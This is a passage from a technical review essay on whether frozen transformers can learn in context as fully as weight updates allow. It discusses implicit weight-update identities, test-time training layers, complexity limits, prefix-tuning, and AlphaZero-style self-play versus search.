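A later result covers transformers that include softmax and are much closer to those in use. In a transformer, an attention layer passes its output to an MLP, which first multiplies it by a weight matrix $W$. In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) compared the input to $W$ with and without the context.

Let $a$ be the attention output for a query token on its own, and $a + \delta$ the output when the context comes before it. With the context, the MLP computes $W(a + \delta) = Wa + W\delta$. To get the same result without the context, somebody would have to add a matrix $\Delta W$ to $W$ such that $\Delta W a = W\delta$. This one works:

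$$\Delta W = \frac{(W\delta)\, a^\top}{\lVert a \rVert^2}$$

Multiplying this matrix by $a$ gives $W\delta$, because $a^\top a = \lVert a \rVert^2$. The matrix has rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of $a^\top$. Of all the matrices that give $W\delta$ when multiplied by $a$, it makes the smallest change to $W$, measured by the sum of its squared entries. Adding it to $W$ also doesn't change the output for any vector at right angles to $a$. A real transformer also adds each layer's input to its output, so the context has to change a bias vector as well.

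A case with two dimensions shows how this works. Let

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and suppose that for a first query the attention output is $a = (1, 0)$ alone and $(1, 1)$ with the context, so $\delta = (0, 1)$ and $W\delta = (0, 1)$. The formula gives

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W + \Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

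With the context and the original weights, the MLP receives $(1, 1)$ and computes $(2, 1)$. With the new weights and no context, it receives $(1, 0)$ and also computes $(2, 1)$.

Now take a second query with the same context. Suppose its attention output is $(1, 1)$ alone and $(2, 1)$ with the context. The MLP should compute $W(2, 1) = (4, 1)$, but the weights that were right for the first query turn $(1, 1)$ into $(2, 2)$. The second query needs its own matrix:

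$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

So the formula gives a different weight change for each query. Lasting learning needs a single weight change for each context that works for every query, which is a stronger condition.

A cleverer choice of matrix can help, though only so far. In this example, adding

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

to $W$ gives the right result for both queries. But it also settles what happens to every other query. A third one with attention output $(0, 1)$ would come out right only if the context happened to shift it by exactly $(1, -1)$. In general, a fixed matrix can match as many independent queries as $a$ has entries, which is thousands in a large model. Beyond that, it matches them all only if $W\delta$ is a linear function of $a$, and softmax attention doesn't guarantee this. Dherin and colleagues accept that for general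 transformers no single fixed update can represent a context exactly.

They also approximated the effect of the context by fitting one fixed matrix to a sample of up to 100 queries. In a one-layer transformer trained on linear regression, this matrix came close to reproducing that effect, including on new queries. But linear regression is about the most favourable test possible, because the effect of the examples on the answer is already close to linear in the query.

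The formula also doesn't save any computation, because finding $\delta$ requires running attention over the whole context for each new token. Dherin and colleagues call the update implicit because no hardware ever performs it. For the coding agent described earlier, Monday's transcript therefore acts like a weight change only while the harness keeps it in the context.

The identity is well supported. In a ten-layer transformer, Dherin and colleagues found that outputs with the context matched outputs with the altered weights to about one part in a million. Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extended an earlier version of the proof to every token position, every layer and a more realistic arrangement of layer normalisation. They note that each position gets a different update and that their result covers only one step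 of token generation. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) proves a similar equivalence for the design of Gemma, Google's family of open models, as long as none of the MLP's hidden values is exactly zero.

But the identity reveals little about learning, because it holds for any prompt, including gibberish, and for any weights, including the random ones a network has before training. Context acts like a rank-one weight change even in an untrained network, which can't learn anything useful from it. Dherin and colleagues also write the token-by-token sequence of implicit updates as gradient descent on a changing loss. They point out that this is just algebra, because any sequence of additions to a matrix can be written that way.

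Evidence that the updates amount to learning has to come from trained models. On linear regression, Dherin and colleagues compared the implicit updates with real fine-tuning on the same examples. The two reduced the error at similar rates and changed the weights in similar directions. When they replaced the attention layer with a recurrent one, the identity still held, but the implicit updates fluctuated without settling. Both networks satisfy the theorem, but only the one with attention learns well from its context.

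For language models, the evidence is less clear. The examples in a prompt might teach the model something, or they might only help it recognise a task it learned in training. Dherin and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Min and colleagues, who replaced the labels in the examples with random ones and found that performance fell only a little, which suggests recognition. They also cite later work by Wei and colleagues, in which larger models did learn from deliberately switched labels. Both results are compatible with the theorem.

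### Making a prompt permanent

In linear attention, one fixed change really can serve every query. The layer's state is a sum over all the tokens so far, so it splits into a part from the prompt and a part from whatever follows. The prompt's part never changes again, and software can compute it once and keep it. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Conversion of In-Context Learning to Model Weights in Linearized-Attention Transformers*, turned this into a method. If $K'$ and $V'$ hold the keys and values of the prompt, they add a bias term $b$ inside the layer:

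$$\text{output} = Q\,(K^\top V + b), \qquad b = K'^\top V'$$

The model then gives the same outputs without the prompt as it did with it, whatever text follows. In the regression example above, the stored quantity, scaled by the step size, is 0.1 × (1×2 + 2×4) = 1, the same value that a gradient step gives the trained weight. The layer can therefore answer every later query the same way without the two examples.

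Chen and colleagues also show why the bias has to be a new term. The layer's existing weights multiply the incoming tokens, so if those tokens are all zero, the result is zero whatever the weights are. The prompt's contribution generally isn't zero in that case, so no adjustment of the existing attention weights can reproduce it for all inputs.

They tested the method on sequences of letters in which certain letters always have the same successor, a pattern the model can learn only from the context. Accuracy was 99.95% with the prompt, 2.23% without it, and 99.95% again when they replaced the prompt with the bias terms. These terms amounted to about 1% of the model's parameters. An operator can add the terms from several prompts, and deleting them restores the original model much more cleanly than undoing a fine-tune.

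With softmax attention, the sum no longer splits as neatly, because each token's share depends on the query and all the other tokens. Chen and colleagues used an approximation to convert prompts for GPT-2 into bias terms. Without its prompt, the model's output scores differed from the prompted ones by 16.56%. Adding the bias terms reduced the difference to 9.17%, so the conversion recovered a bit under half of the prompt's effect. In one example, the prompt stated that Bill Gates was born in Seattle, and the converted model completed "He is the CEO of" with Microsoft, while the original model without the prompt named a cryptocurrency exchange. Chen and colleagues suggest that the approximation could be a starting point for fine-tuning, but concede that it may not be good enough to use alone.

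The exact version is the strongest support in this literature for the view that state and weights are interchangeable, but it is a little less impressive than it sounds. Chen and colleagues point out that writing the layer as a recurrent network shows that adding the bias is the same as starting from a different initial state. Converting the prompt to weights is therefore the same operation as saving the state and loading it later. An ordinary transformer can save its key-value cache in the same way, but that cache grows with the prompt. The matrix in linear attention stays the same size, which limits its capacity, as Schlag and colleagues identified.

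### State that is itself a model

If a matrix is too small a memory, a designer can use a bigger learner as the state. Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, built layers in which the state is the weights $W$ of a small model $f$, and reading a token means training that model on it. The layer derives an input and a target from the token $x_t$, using matrices $\theta_K$ and $\theta_V$, and takes a gradient step on the error:

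$$\ell(W; x_t) = \lVert f(\theta_K x_t; W) - \theta_V x_t \rVert^2, \qquad W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta \nabla \ell(W_{t-1}; x_t)$$

The layer outputs $f(\theta_Q x_t; W_t)$, the result of applying the small model to a third version of the token. Ordinary training sets the $\theta$ matrices before release, which determines the small model's learning task. After that, the matrices stay fixed and only $W$ changes as the layer processes tokens. Tandon and colleagues' later method uses the same two loops.

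Sun and colleagues prove that the older designs are special cases of this layer. If $f$ is a single matrix that starts at zero, and every gradient is computed at that starting point, the layer is exactly linear attention. If the learner keeps all its training data and answers each query with a similarity-weighted average (the Nadaraya–Watson estimator), the layer is ordinary softmax attention. On this view, a key-value cache is the memory of a learner that stores every example and does no further computation until it receives a query.

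| Layer | State | Effect of a new token | Cost per token as the text grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax attention | List of keys and values | Adds a pair to the list | Rises |
| Linear attention | Matrix | Adds $v k^\top$ | Constant |
| Delta rule | Matrix | Corrects the value stored under the key | Constant |
| Sun and colleagues' layers | Weights of a small model | Gradient step on the token | Constant |

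Although the same terms describe all these learners, some perform much better than others. Sun and colleagues started with a 125-million-weight model in the form that equals linear attention, which had a perplexity of 15.23, and improved it one change at a time. That form computed every gradient at the starting weights, so $W$ was only ever one large gradient step from its starting point. The biggest gain came from recomputing the gradient at the current weights after every 16 tokens, which reduced perplexity from 14.05 to 12.35. With this change, $W$ moves in successive steps that each build on the last, as in ordinary training.

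The tests used models with up to 1.3 billion weights and texts of up to 32,000 tokens. With the new layers, predictions kept improving further into the text, as they do with a transformer. With Mamba, a well-known recurrent design, they stopped improving after 16,000 tokens. The main drawback of the new layers was slowness, especially when the small model was a two-layer network.

Whether a model with these layers counts as frozen depends on the definition. Sun and colleagues call the technique test-time training, but they insist that $W$ is a hidden state, not a model parameter, because it starts from the same value for every new text. Such a model may already meet the requirement that weights change during use, even though its released weights file never changes. Anyone who says AGI requires weight updates would then have to be more specific, for example about how long the changes must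 last or how much information they can store.

### Learning at different speeds

Behrouz and colleagues base their account on how often each part of a model changes. They define a part's update frequency as the number of times it changes per unit of time, where one unit is one update on one data point. In a transformer, they assign attention an infinite frequency because it recomputes its output from the context for every token, and the MLP layers a frequency of zero because they never change after training. They argue that pretraining is itself a form of in-context learning, in which the context is the entire training set and the model compresses it into its weights. On this account, learning in the weights and learning in the context are the same kind of process, differing in how often they update and what data they compress.

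Behrouz and colleagues acknowledge a complication. In linear attention, the keys and values don't depend on what the memory already holds, whereas in ordinary training the error signal depends on the current weights, so the network in effect generates its own targets as it goes. The same difference mattered a great deal in Sun and colleagues' experiment.

*Nested Learning* treats learning from context and learning through weight changes as the same process, but it largely argues against relying on frozen models. Behrouz and colleagues compare current language models to a person with anterograde amnesia, who remembers the distant past and the last few minutes but can't form new long-term memories. They propose adding layers that update at a range of rates between that of the context, which changes with every token, and that of frozen weights, which never change. The faster layers adapt more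 quickly but also forget sooner than the slower ones. Their prototype, Hope, showed promising results on tests of continual learning and long contexts.

This seems the right way to interpret the equivalence, because two processes can have the same mathematical form without being equally good at a given job. A model would need somewhere large enough and long-lasting enough to store what an engineer learns in eight months in a codebase. Calling both the context and the weights "memory" doesn't establish whether the context meets those requirements.

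### From a weight change back to a prompt

Most of these proofs start with a context and find a weight change that matches it. People who think frozen models suffice need the reverse: for any useful weight change, a context that has the same effect. This doesn't follow, and the formula of Dherin and colleagues shows why. The context can add only $W\delta$ to what the MLP's first matrix produces, and $W\delta$ is always a combination of the columns of $W$. If $W$ in the two-dimensional example had been

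$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

the second output would be zero for every possible context, whereas a single gradient step on $W$ could change it.

Real networks have a milder form of the same restriction. The first matrix of an MLP commonly turns a vector into one four times as long, so at any one layer a context can shift the result in at most a quarter of the available directions, while training can shift it in all of them. This may not matter much in practice, because pretraining sets the columns of $W$, and the directions a context can shift it in may include nearly everything a task requires. Whether they do depends on the model and on what it has to learn.

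Von Oswald and colleagues do start with a weight change and construct a context that has the same effect, which is what a frozen model needs. The weight change is a gradient step on a linear model, and the context matches its effect for every query. The construction covers one simple kind of learner, inside a network whose weights they chose for that purpose.

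## What a prompt can and cannot make a fixed transformer compute, 2022 to 2025

Von Oswald and colleagues' construction needs one attention layer for each gradient step, so a network with 100 layers can take only about 100 successive steps before it outputs a token, however many examples its context holds. Training has no such limit, because each update starts from the weights the previous one produced. This looks like a basic reason why learning in context should be weaker than changing the weights.

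### The depth of a single pass

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved a general version of this limit by showing that any problem a transformer can solve in one pass is in the complexity class TC0. This class contains the yes-or-no problems that circuits of threshold gates can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input is, and a number of gates that grows only polynomially with the input's length. A threshold gate outputs 1 if enough of its inputs are 1.

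A longer input makes the computation wider but no deeper. A token's vector at layer 5 can draw on earlier tokens' vectors at layer 4, but on nothing higher. Even with a million tokens of context, the longest chain of dependent steps through a 100-layer network is still 100 layers.

The proof assumes that the numbers inside the network have limited precision, with the number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input length. *Transformers in Uniform TC$^0$* (2024) proves the same limit even for transformers with far more precision than any practical system uses.

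Some long calculations need only a fixed number of layers. Threshold circuits can add a list of numbers of any length this way, but they cannot follow five cups through an arbitrarily long list of swaps if, as complexity theorists generally assume, TC0 is smaller than the next class up. Under similar assumptions, Merrill and Sabharwal show that transformers cannot solve systems of linear equations either. These results concern exact answers on sufficiently long inputs, so a real model may still handle short lists of swaps correctly.

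The limit also applies whatever the weights are, so fine-tuning can't raise it for a single pass. Weights still have an advantage because training is a long serial calculation and the weights store its result. A model can therefore answer in one pass a question that took a million updates to learn.

### Writing the steps out

A chain of thought gets around the depth limit. In the cup problem, the model can write down the order of the cups after each swap, so each new line takes only one easy step.

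Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved that a transformer can simulate $t$ steps of a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, by writing $t$ tokens. What this adds depends on how many tokens the model writes for an input of length $n$:

| Tokens written before the answer | Problems the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
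| None | At most those in TC0 |
| About $\log n$ | At most those a computer can solve with memory proportional to $\log n$ |
| Proportional to $n$ | All those a finite-state machine can solve, including the cups, and some others |
| Polynomial in $n$ | Exactly those a computer can solve in polynomial time |

The positive results assume slight changes to the standard architecture and an idealised form of attention that splits its weight equally among the top-scoring tokens. Earlier in 2023, Guhao Feng and colleagues had shown that a chain of thought lets transformers solve a modular arithmetic problem that they probably can't solve without one. Li and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to networks with finite precision. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises their result as showing that a chain of thought lets a network of constant depth solve serial problems that would otherwise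 need proportionally more layers.

The depth limit therefore applies only to single passes, and a frozen model can exceed it by reasoning in writing. But each token it writes requires another pass, and Merrill and Sabharwal call a polynomial number of passes through a large model "likely intractable in practice".

### A million updates, counted in tokens

Suppose a frozen 100-layer transformer has to imitate a training run of a million updates, each depending on the last. Even if each layer can carry out one update, as in von Oswald and colleagues' construction, a single pass covers only 100 updates, a ten-thousandth of the run.

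A token from a vocabulary of about 130,000 carries only 17 bits, roughly one low-precision number. The key-value cache doesn't solve this, because results from the top layer can reach the bottom layer of a later pass only through the written text. After every 100 updates, the model therefore has to write out all of the learner's weights, one per token. If one token could carry all the weights to the next pass, 10,000 tokens would be enough.

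| Weights in the learner | Tokens for a million updates | Time at 100 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | Under 2 minutes |
| 1,000 | 10 million | 28 hours |
| 1 million | 10 billion | About 3 years |

The small adapter that Derehag trained has a million weights, and writing them out once would fill a million-token context window. Each real update to a deep network would also take more than one layer. For learning of this kind, changing the weights directly is far more efficient.

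However, a model doesn't have to imitate training step by step. Trained transformers can do linear regression in fewer steps than plain gradient descent, and a sentence stating the schema rule can replace the updates needed to learn the rule from failed tests. The step count is a problem for frozen models only when a skill has no such shortcut.

### What a prefix does to attention

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, found a limit, unrelated to depth, on prefix-tuning, which keeps the weights fixed and uses gradient descent to choose vectors that go in front of the input at every layer. Many prefixes have no equivalent in text, but every text prompt has an equivalent prefix, so a prompt can't do anything a prefix can't.

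Suppose an attention head gives two input tokens 75% and 25% of its attention. A prefix vector that takes half of the total leaves them with 37.5% and 12.5%, which is still three to one. If $\alpha$ is the prefix's share, $s$ the prefix vector, $W_V$ the matrix that produces values, and $t$ the head's original output, the new output is

$$t' = \alpha W_V s + (1-\alpha)\,t$$

The prefix can pull the output towards the fixed vector $W_V s$, but it can't change which input token the head attends to most. Fine-tuning can, because it changes the matrices that produce the queries and keys.

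Petrov and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to sort numbers in ascending order, and it reached 91% accuracy. Fine-tuning all its weights to sort in descending order gave 85% accuracy, while prefix-tuning gave 0%. Its attention head had learned to attend to the smallest numbers first, and the prefix couldn't reverse that.

Prefixes did better when the new task combined familiar ones. A model that had practised sorting and adding one to each number could do both together with 93% accuracy when given a prefix. On a task that required counting how often each number occurred, accuracy with a prefix was 1%. In a smaller model, a LoRA adapter learned the counting task with 92% accuracy, while a prefix with the same number of trainable values scored 0%.

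Petrov and colleagues conclude that prompts can bring out or combine skills from pretraining but can't teach completely new ones. Their experiments support this for tiny models trained on a handful of tasks, but their theorem covers only one layer with fixed inputs. In a deeper network, a prefix alters the vectors that reach the next layer, so it can affect attention there, though less flexibly than fine-tuning can. Large language models are also trained on far more tasks, so many tasks that look new may be combinations of old ones.

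### Prompts that can produce any function

Petrov (2025) recalls in his doctoral thesis, *Universal In-context Approximation*, that he tried to turn this into a general proof that prompting is limited. He looked for two functions that no single transformer could produce from different prompts, failed to find them, and ended up proving nearly the opposite.

In *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) showed that one attention head with fixed weights can approximate any continuous function on a sphere as closely as desired, given a suitable prefix. Each prefix vector stores a point on the sphere and the function's value there. The input attends most to the nearest points, and the head outputs an average of their values. This is compatible with the earlier theorem because the input only has to attend to the prefix. Despite the word "Pretrained"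 in the title, they constructed the weights by hand instead of training them.

The prefix may have to be extremely long. For a sphere of dimension $m \geq 8$ and an error of $\epsilon$, the bound on its length grows as $\epsilon^{-(10+14m+4m^2)}$. With $m = 8$, the exponent is 378, so halving the error multiplies the bound by $2^{378}$, a number with 114 digits. When training can set the weights, the number of parameters typically grows as $\epsilon^{-m}$, so halving the error with $m = 8$ multiplies it by 256.

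Petrov and colleagues warn that their bound may be far from the true minimum. A later construction, in Hsu and Lai's *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026), needs a much shorter prompt, made of vectors instead of words. For the smoothest functions they cover, in eight dimensions, halving the mean squared error takes about 32 times as many vectors. Petrov and colleagues bound the worst error instead, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Better proofs won't always reduce the number of vectors needed. *Fundamental Limits of Prompt Tuning Transformers* proves that, for one-layer, one-head transformers, the number needed to memorise any dataset grows exponentially with the size of its inputs and with the precision required.

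Hsu and Lai's network has random, untrained weights, but it can still produce any of these functions because the prompt contains the function's values at many points. Whoever writes the prompt must already know the function, so the theorem concerns what a prompt can store and doesn't address how a model would learn the function from experience.

A program can be much shorter than a table of values. In *Ask, and it shall be given*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) constructed a single transformer that can compute anything a computer can, if the prompt contains the right program. The program runs on a simple imaginary machine with two tapes of zeros and ones. Its instructions tell the machine to move along a tape, write a digit, jump to another instruction or halt. The transformer records each step in its chain of thought and can reconstruct the contents of the tapes from that record. A calculation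 of $t$ steps on an ordinary Turing machine takes on the order of $t \log t$ tokens.

Learning algorithms are programs, so a prompt could contain gradient descent and the starting weights of another network, and the frozen transformer could train that network by writing out the steps. This is a strong argument that frozen models suffice in the first sense, that of being enough in principle. But it assumes exact arithmetic, an idealised form of attention and unlimited room to write. A million updates to a million weights take at least a trillion elementary steps, and the logarithmic factor raises that to about 40 trillion tokens. The earlier figure of 10 billion was lower because it assumed that one layer could update every weight at once.

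These theorems can hold despite severe practical limits because the researchers choose a network that suits the proof and allow whatever prompt the proof needs. Changing the network can also shorten that prompt. In *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025), the proof needs far fewer prompt tokens when the first layer of an eight-layer transformer uses an unusual activation function.

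*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves further limits on ordinary text prompts for transformers in general. There are far more possible answers of 1,000 tokens than prompts of 500, so no model can have a 500-token prompt for every such answer. Making the prompt longer eventually causes a different problem, because the question gets a shrinking share of the attention. If the prompt is long enough compared with the answer, the model gives nearly the same answer to all questions with the same length and last token. The theorem doesn't give this length for any real model.

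Yu and colleagues also proved that finding the best prompt of reasonable length is NP-hard, so no efficient method solves every case unless P = NP. This is a weak argument for changing the weights, since finding the best weights for a neural network is NP-hard too. In both cases, practical methods only need to find a solution that is good enough.

### Prompting a network that training produced

In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) argue that a network that learns to predict sequences from many sources should, if training goes well, approximate a Bayesian predictor. It starts with a prior over the sources in its training data and narrows it as it reads. A prompt supplies evidence, which can single out one of these sources but can't add a source that requires substantially different behaviour.

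Small transformers and recurrent networks were trained on sequences of flips from coins whose chance of heads was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. A prefix of six tuned vectors was enough to make the transformer predict a coin with a 20% chance of heads as well as possible. No prefix of six ordinary tokens did as well.

No prefix worked as well for a source that randomly picks one of two coins, with a 20% or an 80% chance of heads, and then keeps flipping it. After three heads and two tails, the 80% coin is four times as likely to be the one in use, so the best prediction is a 68% chance of heads. A predictor that starts by treating all biases as equally likely gives 57%. In this idealised case, a prompt of ordinary tokens acts like extra flips. Adding one head and one tail moves the prediction to 56%, further from the target. Tuned vectors outside the normal vocabulary helped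 but didn't remove the limitation, whereas changing the weights could.

This doesn't prove that the weights have to change after release, because a model that had seen such two-coin sources in pretraining could learn to handle them in context. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to know which tasks are substantially new to a large language model, because nobody can list everything that its pretraining covered.

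### When training produces in-context learning

Petrov leaves open the second reading of "suffice": whether gradient descent would find weights like the ones in his proofs, and whether models trained on internet text already have them. There is better evidence about when training makes a model use its context at all, which is a more basic question.

*Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) describes a model with two predictors, one using the weights and the other using the context, and a gate that learns how to combine them. The model relies on its weights where it has seen enough data to predict well without the context. In-context learning appears where data on each item is scarce, provided the training data is diverse and the context is often useful.

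Suppose the training text mentions thousands of obscure companies once or twice each, usually near a sentence giving their location. The model sees each company too rarely to memorise its location, but it can learn to look back for that sentence. If training continues and the same companies keep appearing, the weights eventually store their locations, and the model shifts towards using the weights instead of the context. In-context learning then fades for those companies. Transformers trained on synthetic data followed this pattern, and making real language models memorise more information also overwrote some of their in-context learning.

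You can't tell from a correct answer whether a model relied on what it learned in training or on the structure of its context. *Dual Process Learning* (2024) proposes a strict test that replaces a word's learned vector with a random one. The random vector contains nothing from training, so a model that still completes the task must be using the structure of its context.

For the coding agent, this suggests that an unwritten rule about a private `schema` folder is a good candidate for in-context learning, because the rule was not in the training data. Changes made to a popular software library since training could be harder to learn, because the model may have seen the old commands thousands of times and could keep using them even with the new manual in its context.

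## Self-play and reinforcement learning, 2017 to 2026: can a frozen model learn a deep skill?

An agent can pick up the `schema` rule from one sentence in a notes file. Playing chess or Go well takes more than knowing the rules, and strong players can't put most of their skill into words. The best-known programs for these games learned by changing their weights over millions of games against themselves. In 2026 Vladimir Nesov, a commentator on AI progress, used chess to argue that a frozen language model can't learn skills this deep from its context.

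### The AlphaZero loop

AlphaZero grew out of AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from the company DeepMind. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), started it with random weights and gave it no human games to learn from. Its network takes a board position $s$ and outputs $(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$, where $\mathbf{p}$ holds a probability for each move and $v$ estimates who will win. Training is a loop:

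1. **Play with search.** Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue. They favour moves that the network rates highly or that have turned out well in earlier simulations, and the network assesses the positions they reach. The program then picks its move according to how often the simulations tried each one. These shares form the vector $\boldsymbol{\pi}$.
2. **Train on the results.** Gradient steps move $\mathbf{p}$ towards $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, and $v$ towards the game's actual result $z$, by lowering the loss
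$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^\top \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$
where the last term keeps the weights small.
3. **Repeat** with the new weights.

Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60% and move B 40%, but the search finds that A loses a few moves later and uses 1,200 of its 1,600 simulations on B. The shares in $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ are then 25% for A and 75% for B, and training moves the network's probabilities towards them. In the next similar position, the network favours B without searching, so the search can use its simulations to examine what happens after B. DeepMind (2017) described the program as becoming its own teacher.

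AlphaGo Zero used the same number of simulations per move throughout its first training run, which lasted three days, so its improvement from random play came from changes in its weights. After 36 hours it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. After 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0.

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, used nearly the same loop for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, and called the result AlphaZero. It overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training on 5,000 chips that played games and 64 that trained the network. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none, while searching 80,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million. *Learning to Play* (2026),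 a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that one method could be both general and strong. The learning method was general, but the researchers trained separate weights for each game.

AlphaZero is the standard example of learning by changing weights, but its weights stay fixed during a match. A frozen network with search can therefore use a superhuman skill, though nobody has shown a frozen network acquiring one.

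### Search as a substitute for training

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues also trained a larger AlphaGo Zero for 40 days and rated it with and without search on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 |
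| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | 3,055 |

Five seconds of search per move added 2,130 Elo points. By the Elo formula, the network alone would be expected to win about one game in 200,000 against the network with search. But a lot of the skill was already in the weights. With one pass per move and no lookahead, the network was only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, which was searching on 176 graphics chips.

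Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how far one can replace the other. He used Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces and try to connect opposite sides of the board. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models on boards of various sizes, then tested some of the 9×9 models with searches of between 1 and 512 positions per move. Each tenfold increase in training compute replaced about a fifteenfold increase in search compute, with no change in playing strength:

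$$\log_{10}(\text{search}) \approx \text{constant} - 1.2\,\log_{10}(\text{training})$$

So a model with a tenth of the training could play equally well with 15 times the search, and one with a hundredth would need about 225 times. Jones's largest search was only 512 times his smallest, so his results cover a little over two tenfold cuts in training. Each model's strength also followed an S-shaped curve as he added search, so the gains eventually levelled off. The exchange rate between training and search is therefore not evidence that enough search could replace all the training.

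The rate surprised Jones, who had expected search to need much less compute than training. His explanation is that a search only has to find a good move in one position, whereas training has to improve play across all of them. Training is done once but search is repeated at every move, so extra search is the more efficient use of compute for a single hard position, and extra training is more efficient for a million games. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes similarly regular gains from training compute in Connect Four and Pentago, but these results don't test how much search the extra training can replace.

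A frozen player also gains nothing lasting from its searches. In the AlphaZero loop, training on the results of each search improves the network used in later ones, so the gains compound. With fixed weights, every search starts from the same network. A harness could save the results in the model's context, but *Learning to Play* puts the number of possible chess positions at $10^{47}$, so hardly any saved position would come up again after the opening. The model would have to generalise from the saved positions to new ones, which is the hard part of learning chess.

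AlphaZero's own experience wouldn't fit in a context either. For each game it learned, it trained on 700,000 batches of 4,096 positions, or nearly 2.9 billion positions. Even at one token each, they would fill a million-token window about 2,900 times. Human grandmasters need far fewer games, so a better learner could probably manage with less, but a frozen model would have to learn more efficiently than AlphaZero did.

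### Nesov's argument

According to Nesov, language models get broad but shallow abilities from pretraining on text, and deep skills from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this kind of training, software checks a model's answers and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. It works very well, but only for skills that the developer prepared tasks for.

In-context learning is a product of pretraining. Nesov thinks it needs far fewer examples than pretraining but is worse at grasping new concepts, and worse still compared with reinforcement learning. He argues that a frozen model can learn the rules of chess from its context but can't learn to play like the best humans from a similar amount of data. He doesn't expect more pretraining to fix this before developers run out of useful text. He would also accept other tests, such as learning in context to solve International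 Mathematical Olympiad problems. He thinks a more relevant case is an AI working on a project that develops its own specialised theory, which the AI would have to become fluent in as it works.

He accepts that context could be enough in principle. A model could have a large recurrent state that passes results from its upper layers back to its lower ones as it reads. The state would hold the skills, and the frozen weights would hold the process that learns them. To see how large such a state could be, he estimates that a data centre with 400,000 current Nvidia chips costs 12 billion dollars a year, or about $3.40 per chip per hour. Ten dollars then buys about 10,600 seconds on one chip, whose memory can deliver 8 terabytes per second. Spread over a million tokens, this comes to

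$$\frac{8 \times 10^{12}\ \text{bytes/s} \times 10{,}600\ \text{s}}{10^6\ \text{tokens}} \approx 85\ \text{GB per token}$$

So for an extra $10 per million tokens, a provider could read a separate 85-gigabyte state for each user at every token. At two bytes per number, the state would hold about 42 billion numbers, as many as the weights in some useful language models. The estimate assumes that the chip reads at full speed, and it leaves out the cost of writing to the state, though a model that updated its state once per block of text would write much less than it read. Even if Nesov's estimate is ten times too high, the state would be far larger than the networks that play superhuman Go.

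He objects that nobody knows how to train a model to update such a state well enough to match reinforcement learning on the weights. His argument therefore falls mainly under the second reading of "suffice", which concerns what training would produce.

Nesov expects companies to get around the problem by automating the creation of reinforcement learning tasks and training models on them before release. Three months on a gigawatt of compute costs $3 billion, which buys 300 trillion tokens at $10 per million. With 16 attempts per task and 20,000 tokens per attempt, that is enough for about a billion tasks. A model trained on that many could have a wide range of deep skills even though its weights are frozen at release. It would still have trouble with a skill that nobody had anticipated and the automatically generated tasks didn't cover.

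One objection is that chess takes a lot of compute to learn compared with other tasks, especially without tree search. Nesov answered that his claim was about in-context learning, and that extending it to other forms of continual learning requires a further argument. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because a model that thinks about a new game for 100,000 tokens has used a tiny fraction of AlphaZero's compute. If it failed to reach grandmaster level, we couldn't tell whether the cause was the frozen weights or the small compute budget.

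Another reply is that a frozen model can already improve at games through notes. Someone can teach Claude an invented game from its rules and a few examples, have it write down its mistakes and the reasons for them, and load the notes into the next session. The better a model is at diagnosing its own mistakes, the more it could improve this way. Nesov responds that some knowledge is useless as notes to look up, and that the model would have to absorb it as a skill, the way a player does by studying games.

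Neither side supported its view with a measured learning curve. Nesov's pessimism about the trend rests on Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro, both released in 2025, and much stronger models have since replaced them. Chess would be a poor test because every large language model's training data includes a great deal about it. A fairer test would use an invented game of similar depth and give the same budget to a frozen model that takes notes and to one that updates its weights.

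### Algorithm distillation and its critics

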